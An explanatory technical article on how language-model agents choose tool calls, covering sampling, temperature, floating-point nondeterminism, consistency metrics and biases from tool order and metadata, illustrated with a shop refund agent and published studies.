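# Letting language models choose tools: reliability, cascading failures, and when to fix the choice in code

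## How a language model turns a request into a tool call

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action. The actions are calls to software tools, which are functions that look up a record, search the web, run code, send a message or move money. A language model only produces text, so it writes a tool call, and the surrounding program executes it. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments.

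In most agents the model also decides which tool to call next, or whether to call none. Developers call this decision tool selection. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a design that most agent frameworks share and seldom defend. It appeals to developers because one prompt replaces pages of code that would otherwise have to anticipate every path through a task. But the model's decision comes from a probability distribution, so it can differ between two runs (a run is one execution of the agent on one task). It can also be wrong, and a wrong call can damage every step after it. Developers can instead write some or all of the choices as static logic, meaning rules in ordinary code that the model cannot change during the run. Which choices to write that way depends a good deal on how the model produces a tool call.

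An agent that handles refund requests for an online shop might have a tool catalogue with five entries. The catalogue is the set of names, descriptions and parameter lists that the model receives. The tool `find_order` looks up an order, and `check_policy` checks whether the shop's returns policy covers it. Both only read data, so an unnecessary call wastes a little time and money but doesn't change the shop's records. The other three tools have side effects, which are changes outside the agent. `issue_refund` pays the customer, `send_email` emails the customer, and `close_ticket` marks the case as finished. A clerk can reopen a ticket in seconds, but recovering a refund from the wrong person is harder, and nobody can unsend an email.

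### One turn of the loop

Suppose a customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived broken and that she would like her money back. The program sends the model her message, the shop's standing instructions and the tool catalogue as text. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the tool definitions go into the system message (the instructions that precede the conversation) and take up context and cost money like any other input. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the template for its own models: a sentence about the available tools, formatting instructions, the definitions, and then the developer's instructions. The model therefore receives only the name, description and parameter list of `issue_refund`, not the code behind it.

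The model then generates a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The reply can be plain text for the customer, but here it is a tool call, made up of tokens that spell `find_order` followed by the argument `{"order_id": "4417"}`. Nothing has happened in the shop's systems yet. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* describes the model's output as a suggestion and makes the program responsible for executing it. The program parses the reply, matches the name to a function, decodes the arguments and runs the function. OpenAI's sample code raises an error if the program doesn't handle a function with that name.

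The result, say an order for a £40 kettle delivered twelve days ago, goes back to the model as text with an identifier that links it to the call. The model generates its next reply from its context, which now contains the tool definitions, the customer's message, its own call and the result. If all goes well, it calls `check_policy`, then `issue_refund`, `send_email` and `close_ticket`, and finishes with a line of text. Including the first call, that makes six turns, and on each one the model could have called any of the five tools or answered in text.

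A single reply can also contain several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will. The refund agent could then propose `check_policy` and `issue_refund` together, requesting the refund before it has seen the result of the policy check. Developers can limit the model to at most one call per reply. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* also describes an option, asynchronous tool calling, that lets the model call other tools while the program is still running an earlier one.

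### The probability of a tool name

Before each token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. It draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A tool name usually spans several tokens, so its probability is the product of theirs, each conditional on the tokens before it. If the vocabulary splits `issue_refund` into three pieces, then

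P(issue_refund) = P(issue) × P(_ref | issue) × P(und | issue_ref)

With made-up token probabilities of 0.60, 0.99 and 1.00, the name `issue_refund` has a probability of about 0.59. The first token almost entirely determines the choice, because no other tool in the catalogue begins with "issue". If the catalogue gains a sixth tool called `issue_credit`, the model chooses between the two at the second token. If it gives the refund a probability of 0.70 and the credit 0.30 at that point, `issue_refund` has an overall probability of 0.42 and `issue_credit` 0.18.

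The same rule applies to the arguments. A model that picks the right tool with probability 0.95, and then writes the right order number with probability 0.98, gets the whole call right with probability 0.93. If it writes order 4471 instead of 4417 in a refund request, the call is well formed and uses the right tool, but it pays the wrong person. For this reason OpenAI suggests that developers not have the model fill in values the program already has. In its example, a refund tool takes no parameters, and code supplies the order number.

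Many current models also write out reasoning before they act. Developers cannot turn this off on Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. The reasoning is also made of generated tokens, and the probability of each tool name depends on it. If the reasoning ends with the conclusion that the returns policy should be checked first, a call to `check_policy` is nearly certain. Two runs with different reasoning can therefore lead to different tools, even though each choice is nearly certain given its reasoning.

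Control flow is the order in which a program's steps execute. Qi and colleagues describe letting a model decide what to do next as "sampling a control-flow edge from a probability distribution".

### What temperature changes

Temperature is a number, T, by which the software divides the scores before it converts them into probabilities. For two tools with scores s₁ and s₂, and treating each name as a single token for simplicity, the first tool's probability is

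P(tool 1) = e^(s₁/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + e^(s₂/T)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)/T))

At a given temperature, the relative probability of two tools depends only on the gap between their scores. Suppose `find_order` has just returned the details of the kettle, and the model scores `issue_refund` 2 points above `check_policy`. At temperature 1, `issue_refund` has a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88%. Halving the temperature doubles the effective gap to 4 and raises the probability to 98%.

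| Temperature | Probability of the favoured tool | Chance that two runs pick the same tool | Correct choices in 1,000 runs if the favoured tool is right | Correct choices in 1,000 runs if the favoured tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 61% | 731 | 269 |
| 1 | 88% | 79% | 881 | 119 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 96% | 982 | 18 |

The last column shows the correct next call for this customer, since the shop wants a policy check before any payment. The agent makes that check next in 119 runs out of 1,000 at temperature 1, and in 18 at 0.5. The lower setting makes the agent more consistent but, in this case, wrong more often. It would have helped if the policy result had already been in the context and `issue_refund` had been the right next call. Lowering the temperature strengthens whatever preference the model has, whether or not that preference is right. As T approaches zero, the formula gives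 the highest-scoring tool every time, although in practice some variation remains even at that setting.

The common advice to lower the temperature for tool calls is out of date for many recent models. Google's function-calling guide recommends a value such as 0 for "more deterministic and reliable function calls", but its *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom values, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, and Google's migration advice for newer Flash and Flash-Lite models lists temperature among the deprecated parameters that developers must remove. OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature from GPT-6 requests unless they have set reasoning effort to "none", a level that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer. Claude Opus 4.7 also ignores temperature, according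 to the *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. These changes leave the provider, rather than the developer, to set how strongly the model favours its most likely options, and they do not make the choice of tool deterministic.

### Settings that restrict the choice

Providers also offer a request field that sets whether the model may, must or must not call a tool. The names differ between providers, but the options are much the same.

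| Effect | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides | `auto` | `auto` | `AUTO` |
| The model must call some tool | `required` | `any` | `ANY` |
| The model must call one named tool | the function's name | `tool`, with a name | `ANY`, with one permitted name |
| The model may call no tool | `none` | `none` | `NONE` |

The usual default lets the model call any available tool or answer in words. Requiring a tool call rules out a plain answer, but the model still chooses which tool to call. That suits a step at which the agent must act, but it is a poor setting for a whole run, because an agent that has closed the ticket still has to call something, and the most likely call may be a second `send_email`. If the setting names one tool, the model chooses only the arguments.

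Anthropic explains that, to force a tool call, its interface writes the opening of the model's reply in advance, so the model can only continue with the call. This prevents the model from explaining itself in words first, even if the prompt tells it to.

Some models no longer offer this control. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accept only `auto` and `none`, and return an error when a request forces a call, whether to any tool or to a named one. Anthropic recommends that developers say in the prompt when a tool applies. Such an instruction makes a call more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so a shop that needs `check_policy` to run at a given point on these models has to ensure this in its own code.

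A separate option, called strict by OpenAI and Anthropic, makes the arguments conform to the tool's declared format. Google's `VALIDATED` mode is similar and still lets the model answer in words. These options prevent malformed calls, such as a refund with a word where the amount should be, but they don't check whether the shop owes the refund.

### Deterministic, consistent, correct

Google's phrase about "deterministic and reliable" calls combines properties that don't always occur together. A process is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input and state, even if that output is wrong. It is consistent to the extent that repeated runs agree, and correct when the choice suits the task. Lowering the temperature in the two-tool example made the choice more consistent, raising agreement between two runs from 79% to 96%. The choice was still not deterministic, and whether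 the agent became more reliable depended entirely on which tool the model favoured.

Code that calls `issue_refund` after every `find_order` is deterministic but wrong, because it also refunds orders that the policy excludes. A model that picks `check_policy` in 98 runs out of 100 is usually right and highly consistent, but not deterministic. Inconsistency can also be harmless. If the customer's message already names the item and the delivery date, the agent might read the policy before the order in some runs and after it in others, and still issue the same correct refund.

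Qi and colleagues illustrate the case for determinism with a task that needs no judgement about order, which is to fetch eight web pages, summarise each and write a report. A short loop in code visits all eight. A model that picks each step may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. The example is an illustration from a workshop position paper, not a measurement. The loop guarantees only that every listed page is visited, not that the programmer listed the right ones.

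Each property also needs its own kind of evidence. A developer can establish that a routing rule is deterministic by reading it and the code it depends on. Testing consistency requires more repeated runs than one might expect. If the favoured tool has a probability of 98%, there is about a 70% chance that twenty test runs in a row all pick it and the developer never sees the alternative. Judging correctness requires a standard from outside the agent, which in the kettle example is the shop's returns policy. Twenty runs that all choose `issue_refund` are consistent, but each one goes to payment without checking that policy.

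## Why identical requests can produce different tool calls

If the shop's program sends the message about the broken kettle twice, with the same instructions and tool catalogue, the agent may call `find_order` and then `check_policy` the first time, but `find_order` and then `issue_refund` the second time. The difference can come from random token sampling, rounding in calculating the token probabilities, a change of model or provider, or a tool returning a different result.

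### The random draw

Sampling is the only deliberate source of variation. In the two-tool example at temperature 1, two runs pick different tools about 21% of the time. Developers sometimes try to remove this variation by fixing the seed, the number that starts the software's random-number generator. But a seed repeats a run only if the model also computes the same probabilities and the software uses its random numbers in the same way, and neither is guaranteed on a busy server. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampler that addresses the second problem by computing the randomness directly from the seed, so the same probabilities and seed always give the same token.

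*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs of GPT-5, a model that doesn't let developers set the temperature, on the same 43 software requirements. The success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements.

### Rounding at temperature zero

Some variation remains even at temperature zero, when the software always picks the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the scores.

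Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders and get different results in BF16, a 16-bit number format common for language models. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Starting from 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives 1, because each sum rounds back down to 1. With 32-bit numbers (FP32), both orders give the same answer.

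A model's score for a token comes from many sums like this, and their order depends partly on how busy the server is. Servers process requests from many customers together in batches, and the routines on the graphics processor (GPU) split up the additions differently for different batch sizes. The number of requests in the batch can therefore affect the kettle request, although, as Gond and colleagues explain, what the other customers wrote has no effect on it.

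The shift usually doesn't change which token is chosen. If the model scores `issue_refund` 2 points above `check_policy`, rounding will not reverse their order, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case that Yuan and colleagues recorded, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so greedy decoding chose a different word. Every later token depends on that word, so the rest of the two texts can differ as well.

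Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then again under normal batching, with 512 tokens of output each. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no further stretch of matching tokens.

Near-ties are more likely to occur in long outputs. Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of maths problems, over 90% of the answers diverged at some point when the model ran in BF16, against 2.2% in FP32. On a harder set, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve set-ups. However, that set has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points.

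Developers who use a model through a provider's API see the same variation but can't inspect its cause. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on eight multiple-choice tasks, running each task ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed. Accuracy on a task varied by up to 15% between runs. On college mathematics, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for only half the questions, and for no question was its full text identical in all ten. On a simple navigation task, it chose the same option every time for 99.6% of questions. When the researchers ran one of the models on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its output was deterministic. This is consistent with batching being the cause, but doesn't prove it for the hosted models.

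Some evidence suggests the problem can be small. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that 1% to 7% of outputs differed as text under greedy decoding, but that a model acting as judge rated over 99% as equivalent. The task probably explains much of the gap between these results. Atil and colleagues found that agreement fell as outputs grew longer, and an agent that reasons before each of several calls produces a long output.

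### What deterministic inference can remove

The simplest way to make the arithmetic repeatable is to process each request alone, but this wastes most of the GPU's capacity. Engineers can instead use routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In tests by Gond and colleagues, the serving program SGLang lost 24% to 36% of its throughput when it used such routines.

The LLM-42 system generates tokens at full speed and then recomputes them in fixed-size blocks, so that the order of additions in the second pass never varies. It keeps the tokens that match and regenerates the text from the first mismatch. More than half of the requests needed no regeneration. Operators can turn on guaranteed deterministic output for individual requests. With one such request among eleven, the server produced 911 tokens a second, compared with 931 without the guarantee and about 415 in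 SGLang's deterministic mode.

The guarantee holds only for fixed sampling settings. It also holds only within one GPU architecture, as Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. Different generations of GPU use different routines, which round differently. Cooper and colleagues wrote replacement routines that produced bit-for-bit identical results on three Nvidia architectures in every case they tested. These routines cover a model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic, but not all of its operations.

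Deterministic inference also needs identical input to repeat an output, and the input can change without the developer noticing. Cooper and colleagues found that the prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of outputs diverged between GPUs on otherwise identical prompts. They had to hold the date constant to measure the hardware's effect.

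At most, deterministic inference ensures that the refund agent makes the same call whenever its whole context is the same, whether or not that call is right. A shop that rents its model gets this only if the provider runs deterministic inference.

### A new model, or a new result from a tool

Changing the model alters every score, including those that were nowhere near a tie. The model can change without any edit to the shop's code if the model name in the request is an alias that the provider later points to a newer version. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested an open model, Qwen3-32B, and DeepSWE-preview, a version of it trained further on coding tasks. In the same agent program, Qwen3-32B solved 23.9% of tasks and DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4%. Moving an open model to another provider is a smaller change because the weights stay the same, but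 the number format, the GPUs and the prompt template may all differ.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes that developers record the prompt, model version, sampling settings and tool permissions before a run and keep them fixed during it. The record shows whether two runs used the same model version, though a provider can still retire that version.

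Tools also add variation, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists the behaviour of external services among the sources of randomness in tests of agents. In the refund example, `find_order` may time out in one run and return a result in the next. It may also show that the kettle arrived fourteen days ago when called on Monday, and fifteen days ago when called on Tuesday. If the shop accepts returns for fourteen days, the agent should act differently on Tuesday. To measure how much of the variation comes from the model, a developer has to replay the same tool results in every test run.

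### Measuring whether two runs match

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, uses tools that always return the same output for the same input, and scores how closely repeated runs agree. The first of the two main scores is tool-sequence similarity, which compares the names of the tools in order. For two runs,

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other) / (length of the longer sequence)

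where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one tool name. The score for a set of runs is the average over all pairs, and it reaches 1 only if every run has the same sequence.

Suppose one refund run makes all five calls, from `find_order` to `close_ticket`, and another skips only `check_policy`. The runs differ by one edit and the longer one has five calls, so their similarity is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. Skipping only `send_email` would also give 0.8. That would leave a customer without a message, whereas skipping the policy check can lead the shop to pay money it doesn't owe.

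Averaging over many runs makes the omission even harder to see. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and only pairs that mix a complete run with an incomplete one score below 1.

| Runs out of ten that omit `check_policy` | Tool-sequence similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.00 |

The score never falls below 0.89, and an agent that skips the check every time gets full marks.

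The second score, argument consistency, compares the calls at the same position in two runs. It is the number of argument values the calls share divided by the number of distinct values across both. Suppose one run calls `issue_refund` with order 4417, £40 and the reason "arrived broken", and another changes only the reason, to "damaged in transit". The calls share two of four distinct values, so the score is 0.5. The score would also be 0.5 if the second run kept the reason but wrote order 4471, even though the refund would then go to the wrong customer.

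### Yagubyan's 1,140 runs

In the study, six models each attempted 19 office tasks, ten times per task, at temperature 1.0. The tasks used ten simulated tools for functions such as email, calendars and product data. Some tasks were precise, such as scheduling a 30-minute design review with Bob at a stated time. Four were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." Newer generations have since replaced these models.

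| Model | Tool-sequence similarity | Argument consistency | Different tool sequences in ten runs (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order but varied the arguments more. Their final messages to the user matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the tool calls were the same, so a test that requires identical final messages would fail on nearly every run.

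Both scores were lower for vague requests. Tool-sequence similarity was 0.79 on the vague tasks and 0.89 on the rest, and argument consistency was 0.52 on the vague tasks and 0.72 on the rest. Yagubyan concludes that developers gain more consistency from clearer tasks than from a different model. The data support this for arguments, where the models did not differ significantly. But the models did differ in how consistently they chose tools, and Llama scored well below the others.

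Agents also succeeded more often when their tool sequences were more consistent. Yagubyan found that they completed 90.2% of runs correctly when tool-sequence similarity was above 0.90, and 61.2% when it was below. Argument consistency had no significant relationship with success, and Yagubyan calls variation in arguments "benign".

This is a correlation, and part of it comes from how the study defines a correct run, which requires, among other things, that the agent call every required tool. A run that omits a required tool is wrong by definition, and it also lowers the similarity score unless the other runs omit it too. A difficult task could also make an agent both inconsistent and wrong, in which case forcing it to repeat itself would not help. A score above 0.90 also doesn't show that the agent reliably performs a single critical step. The refund agent that skips `check_policy` in three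 runs out of ten scores 0.91 and would fall in the high group.

The finding on arguments also needs careful interpretation, because many of the differences could not affect the result, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. An average over such cases is a poor guide to how often a model writes the wrong order number on a payment, or to what that mistake costs.

### Where runs part

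In Yagubyan's study, 60% of first differences between runs came in the first two steps. He suggests comparing the first two calls of each live run with those of a reference run and flagging any difference. For the refund agent, this would catch a missing `check_policy`, which belongs at step two, but not a second `send_email` at the end. The 60% is less striking because even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls, so two runs had few later steps at which they could first differ.

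Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 much longer runs on 500 tasks that ask an agent to fix a reported fault in real software, using three open models, two agent programs and two temperature settings. Two runs on the same task typically first differed within the first 1% of the run. For DeepSWE-preview, the median point of first difference was the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature zero. The lower setting delayed this point, but overall scores varied just as much from run to run. Temperature zero also cut DeepSWE-preview's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4% in one of the two agent programs.

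Two runs can word their reasoning differently and still make the same tool call, but a change of wording can also decide the result. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero set out to change the `Paginator` class in Django, a web framework. Their first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code." The first run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

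Both runs first called the same tool, a command line, and only the argument differed, so tool-sequence similarity would show no difference on that step. This limits how widely Yagubyan's result on arguments applies. The choice of tool determines most of what happens when an agent has many narrow tools, but nearly the whole decision is in the argument when the agent has one tool that can run any command.

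### Newer models

The best evidence on recent models comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, five times on each task. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it and left reasoning models on their default settings. The tasks came from GAIA, which covers general research and file handling, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service with refunds, bookings and cancellations. They used only the 26 τ-bench tasks that earlier work had found free of errors.

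All 15 models had low outcome consistency, which measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it tries a task. The score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so it falls sharply when results are mixed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs, or fails in all five, scores 1. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The newest models did not reliably score higher than older ones on both sets of tasks, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a more capable model has more ways to do a task and so varies more between them.

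They also compared the actions in each run, using the same edit-distance formula as Yagubyan for the order and a separate measure for the mix. The agents chose a similar mix of actions each time but varied the order more. For the refund agent, the order can matter as much as the mix. A run that calls `issue_refund` before `check_policy` contains the same five calls as a correct run, so its mix matches perfectly, but the shop has paid the refund before checking whether its policy allows it.

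Mandl and colleagues suggest a more useful comparison. Before the run, the developer lists the properties of the result that later steps depend on, and two runs count as equivalent if they agree on those properties. For the refund agent, the list might be whether the policy check came before the payment, which order the agent refunded, how much it paid and how many times. Two runs that differed only in the wording of the email would then be equivalent, but a run that skipped `check_policy` would not be equivalent to one that called it, even if the rest of the sequence matched.

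## What tilts a model toward one tool over another

Random variation can change the refund agent's choice even when its context stays the same. Other influences push the choice in the same direction on every run. For example, if the program lists one email tool above another, the model may call the first one nearly every time just because it comes first. Repeated runs don't reveal this tilt because their choices match, and deterministic inference reproduces it exactly.

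A model's tilt toward one tool can affect its choice most when several tools can do the same job. This is common when developers connect an agent to tools written by other people, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for offering tools to agents. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) found 169 entries named `send_email`, with 78 different parameter lists, in a collection of 367,174 MCP tools. The model can tell tools that do the same job apart only by the server's name, the tool's name, the description, the parameter list and the order in which they appear.

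### Changing one field at a time

Li and colleagues tested five models in August and September 2026: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. The five tasks were sending an email, looking up the weather, placing an order, reporting an issue in a software project and proposing a change to its code. Each task had 50 requests, none of which named a server or tool. The model received a request and two, three or five tools that could all fulfil it. The researchers recorded which tool the model called but did not run the tool.

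The tools in a comparison differed in only one field, such as the description. The researchers also rotated the order, so that each tool appeared equally often in each position. They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard statistical model of choice, to separate the effect of the field from the effect of position. It gives each tool a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(tool i) = e^(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

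Here xᵢ is 1 if tool i has one version of the field and 0 if it has the other. For names and parameter lists, 1 means the version more common among real tools. For descriptions, it means the fuller version. β measures how strongly the model favors that version, and γᵢ measures how strongly it favors position i over the last position. The formula has the same form as the one that turns token scores into probabilities, but the researchers estimated β and γ from the observed choices.

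Suppose a model is choosing between two tools, A and B, and the first position has a pull of 2. The table shows how often the model would choose A if A has the favoured version of the field. The values are made up but similar in size to some that the study measured.

| Effect of the field (β) | A chosen when listed first | A chosen when listed second | Average over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
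| 0 (no effect) | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| 1 | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88% | 94% |

A developer who tested only one order could misjudge which wording the model prefers. With β at 1, the model favours A's wording, but it would still choose B 73% of the time if the test always listed A second.

### Position

When two order-placing tools differed only in their server name or tool name, all five models chose the one listed first in 92% to 100% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it every time, even when the second tool had a fuller description. A difference in the parameter list could outweigh position. In 97% of trials, GPT-5.4 mini chose a tool with separate parameters for the customer, item and quantity over one that grouped them in a single object, and it chose the first-listed tool only 51% of the time.

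Position probably matters less in a real catalogue, where tools tend to differ in several fields at once. Li and colleagues tested this with pairs of email tools that differed in all four fields. For the four models with precise estimates, the effect of being listed first was between 0.71 and 2.46, and the effect of the parameter list was larger for each model.

If the program lists tools in the order their servers respond, that order may change between runs, and a model that favors certain positions may then choose a different tool. Sorting the catalogue the same way each time prevents this, but the tool listed first still may not be the best one.

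### Names, descriptions and parameter lists

The three-tool comparisons give 30 results for each field, because the researchers split the requests for one of the five tasks into two formats. In a few cases the model's choices were so one-sided that the statistical model could not produce a finite estimate.

| Field | Finite estimates | Clearly different from zero | Of those, in favour of the common or fuller version |
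|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter list | 28 | 23 | 22 |
| Description | 30 | 21 | 21 |
| Server name | 29 | 19 | 17 |
| Tool name | 29 | 6 | 6 |

Parameter lists also had the largest effects. Among the estimates that clearly differed from zero, the median size of β was 3.82 for parameter lists, which makes one tool about 46 times as likely to be chosen as the other when position is held equal. The median for server names was 1.48, which makes it about four times as likely.

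The effect of a parameter list depends heavily on its wording. In one test, two email tools differed only in the name of the recipient field, which was `to` in one and `recipient_id` in the other. The models chose the `recipient_id` tool in only 1% to 10% of trials. When that field was renamed `receiver`, they chose the tool in 35% to 51% of trials, close to an even split. The word "receiver" never appeared in the requests, so the tool didn't need to share a word with them to be chosen that often. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` implies an internal identifier, whereas the requests supplied email addresses.

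A further test supports this explanation. When both tools had the same short description of the recipient field, the preference for `to` nearly disappeared, and the models chose the tool with `to` in 50% to 60% of trials. Describing a misleading parameter may therefore be enough when a developer can't rename it. But adding field descriptions to the order-placing tools had no consistent effect, so descriptions don't always remove preferences over parameter lists.

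The wording of the request also affects the choice. All five models favoured a tool with separate fields for a project's owner and name when the request gave them separately. This preference weakened in every model when the request combined the two into one path, and Qwen3.7-Plus switched to favouring the tool with a single field.

Models generally chose a tool more often when it had a fuller description, but the effect depended on the other tools available. In the email task, three of the five models favoured tools with fuller descriptions when only a minority of the tools had them. When most of the tools had them, the advantage disappeared, and Gemini 3.5 Flash favoured the brief description. A test with one set of tools may therefore not predict which tool a model will choose after the catalogue changes.

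*BiasBusters* (2025) gives descriptions a larger role and concludes that models distinguish tools with similar functions mainly by what their descriptions mean. The two results conflict less than they first appear to, because Li and colleagues compared a brief description with a fuller one, and both already stated what the tool did. Their study therefore doesn't show what happens when descriptions differ more. The size of each effect also depends on the edit. For example, renaming `to` to `receiver` changed the parameter list but had little effect.

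Exposure to a tool during training may also make a model prefer it. *BiasBusters* tested this by further training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on text saturated with one tool's name and description. That tool never came close to a dominant share of the model's choices, which suggests that exposure explains only part of the bias.

All of these results come from single requests in English, with reasoning turned off where possible. The study does not test whether a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts would compare the tools more carefully or find reasons for the same preference.

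### Preference and error

In most of these comparisons, every tool could do what the user asked, so no choice was wrong. A model that picks the `to` tool in 99% of trials has a strong preference, but it would also have completed the task with the other tool, so its score on a test of task success would be the same either way.

A model's preference among adequate tools can still matter to the person who runs the agent. Suppose the shop connects two email tools, and only one saves a copy of each message with the customer's order. Either can tell the customer about her refund, but if the model favours the tool that keeps no copy, the shop has no record of those emails, even though no task appears to fail.

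To test whether these preferences can lead to errors, Li and colleagues compared an email tool that had an optional `cc` field with one that didn't. When the request didn't mention copying anyone, the models mostly chose whichever tool came first. When it asked for a copy to a named address, all five models chose the tool with the `cc` field in every valid trial, even when it came second.

A misleading parameter name still led some models to choose the wrong tool. The researchers repeated the test after renaming the recipient field of the `cc` tool to `recipient_id`. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus still chose `cc` every time, but GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in only 53.0% to 67.4% of trials. In the rest, they chose a tool that could not send the copy. Neither tool described its fields, so adding field descriptions is an obvious first thing to try.

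### Larger catalogues

A larger catalogue of tools gives the model more ways to choose wrongly. Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *HumanMCP* with 500 requests, each with one correct tool. They added random tools as distractors and counted how often the model picked the correct one. The three models in the main test were small and are now old.

| Tools in the catalogue | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
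|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.2% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| 50 | 92.4% | 91.9% | 93.6% |
| 100 | 88.2% | 88.6% | 88.2% |

Each model's score fell by 9 to 10 percentage points as the number of tools rose from 10 to 100. With 500 requests, the sampling error on a score of 88% is about 3 points either way, so the fall is real, but the differences between the models at 100 tools are not meaningful. Laddha and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.4% with 500 tools and 65% with 2,000.

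A simple calculation helps to interpret these figures. Suppose every distractor is equally tempting, with a weight w relative to the correct tool. In a catalogue of n tools, the chance of a correct choice is then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)w)

Gemini's score of 98.4% with ten tools implies a w of about 0.0018. At that value, the formula predicts 85% with 100 tools, 53% with 500 and 22% with 2,000. Gemini did better than predicted at every size, and by a wide margin in the largest catalogues. One likely reason is that the model is very unlikely to pick most random tools by mistake, and the errors come from a few close competitors. For example, `issue_credit` might add much more risk to the refund agent than a weather tool, which adds little.

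Some of the apparent errors may also be preferences. The test accepts only one tool as correct, but a random sample from a large collection can include another that would do the job. The larger the sample, the more likely this is. The study shows that models find the designated tool less often in larger catalogues, but it may overstate how often they pick a tool that can't do the task.

The evidence on a newer model is less clear. *EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on investigations of natural disasters, such as working out the severity of a heatwave from weather records. Six general tools, for jobs such as reading files and running Python code, were enough for every task. The researchers then added more specialised tools. The score, out of 100, combines the correctness of the answer with the quality of the work that led to it, so it measures much more than tool selection.

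GPT-5.5's score fell 9.8 points, from 65.0 with six tools to 55.2 with 170, but the decline was uneven. The score fell to 58.7 with ten tools, stayed near 60 with 20 to 70, and rose to 63.5 with 100. The agent did better with 100 tools than with ten, which would be unexpected if each extra tool did a little harm.

The sample is probably too small to show a reliable pattern. The average number of tool calls per task is always a multiple of 0.05, which suggests about 20 tasks in each condition. When Cui and colleagues replaced the tools' names with uninformative ones on the same tasks, the score fell by 8.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 23.6 points to a rise of 6.3. A fall of 9.8 points on so few tasks could also be largely chance. The agent did use 19% more tokens with 170 tools than with six in this test.

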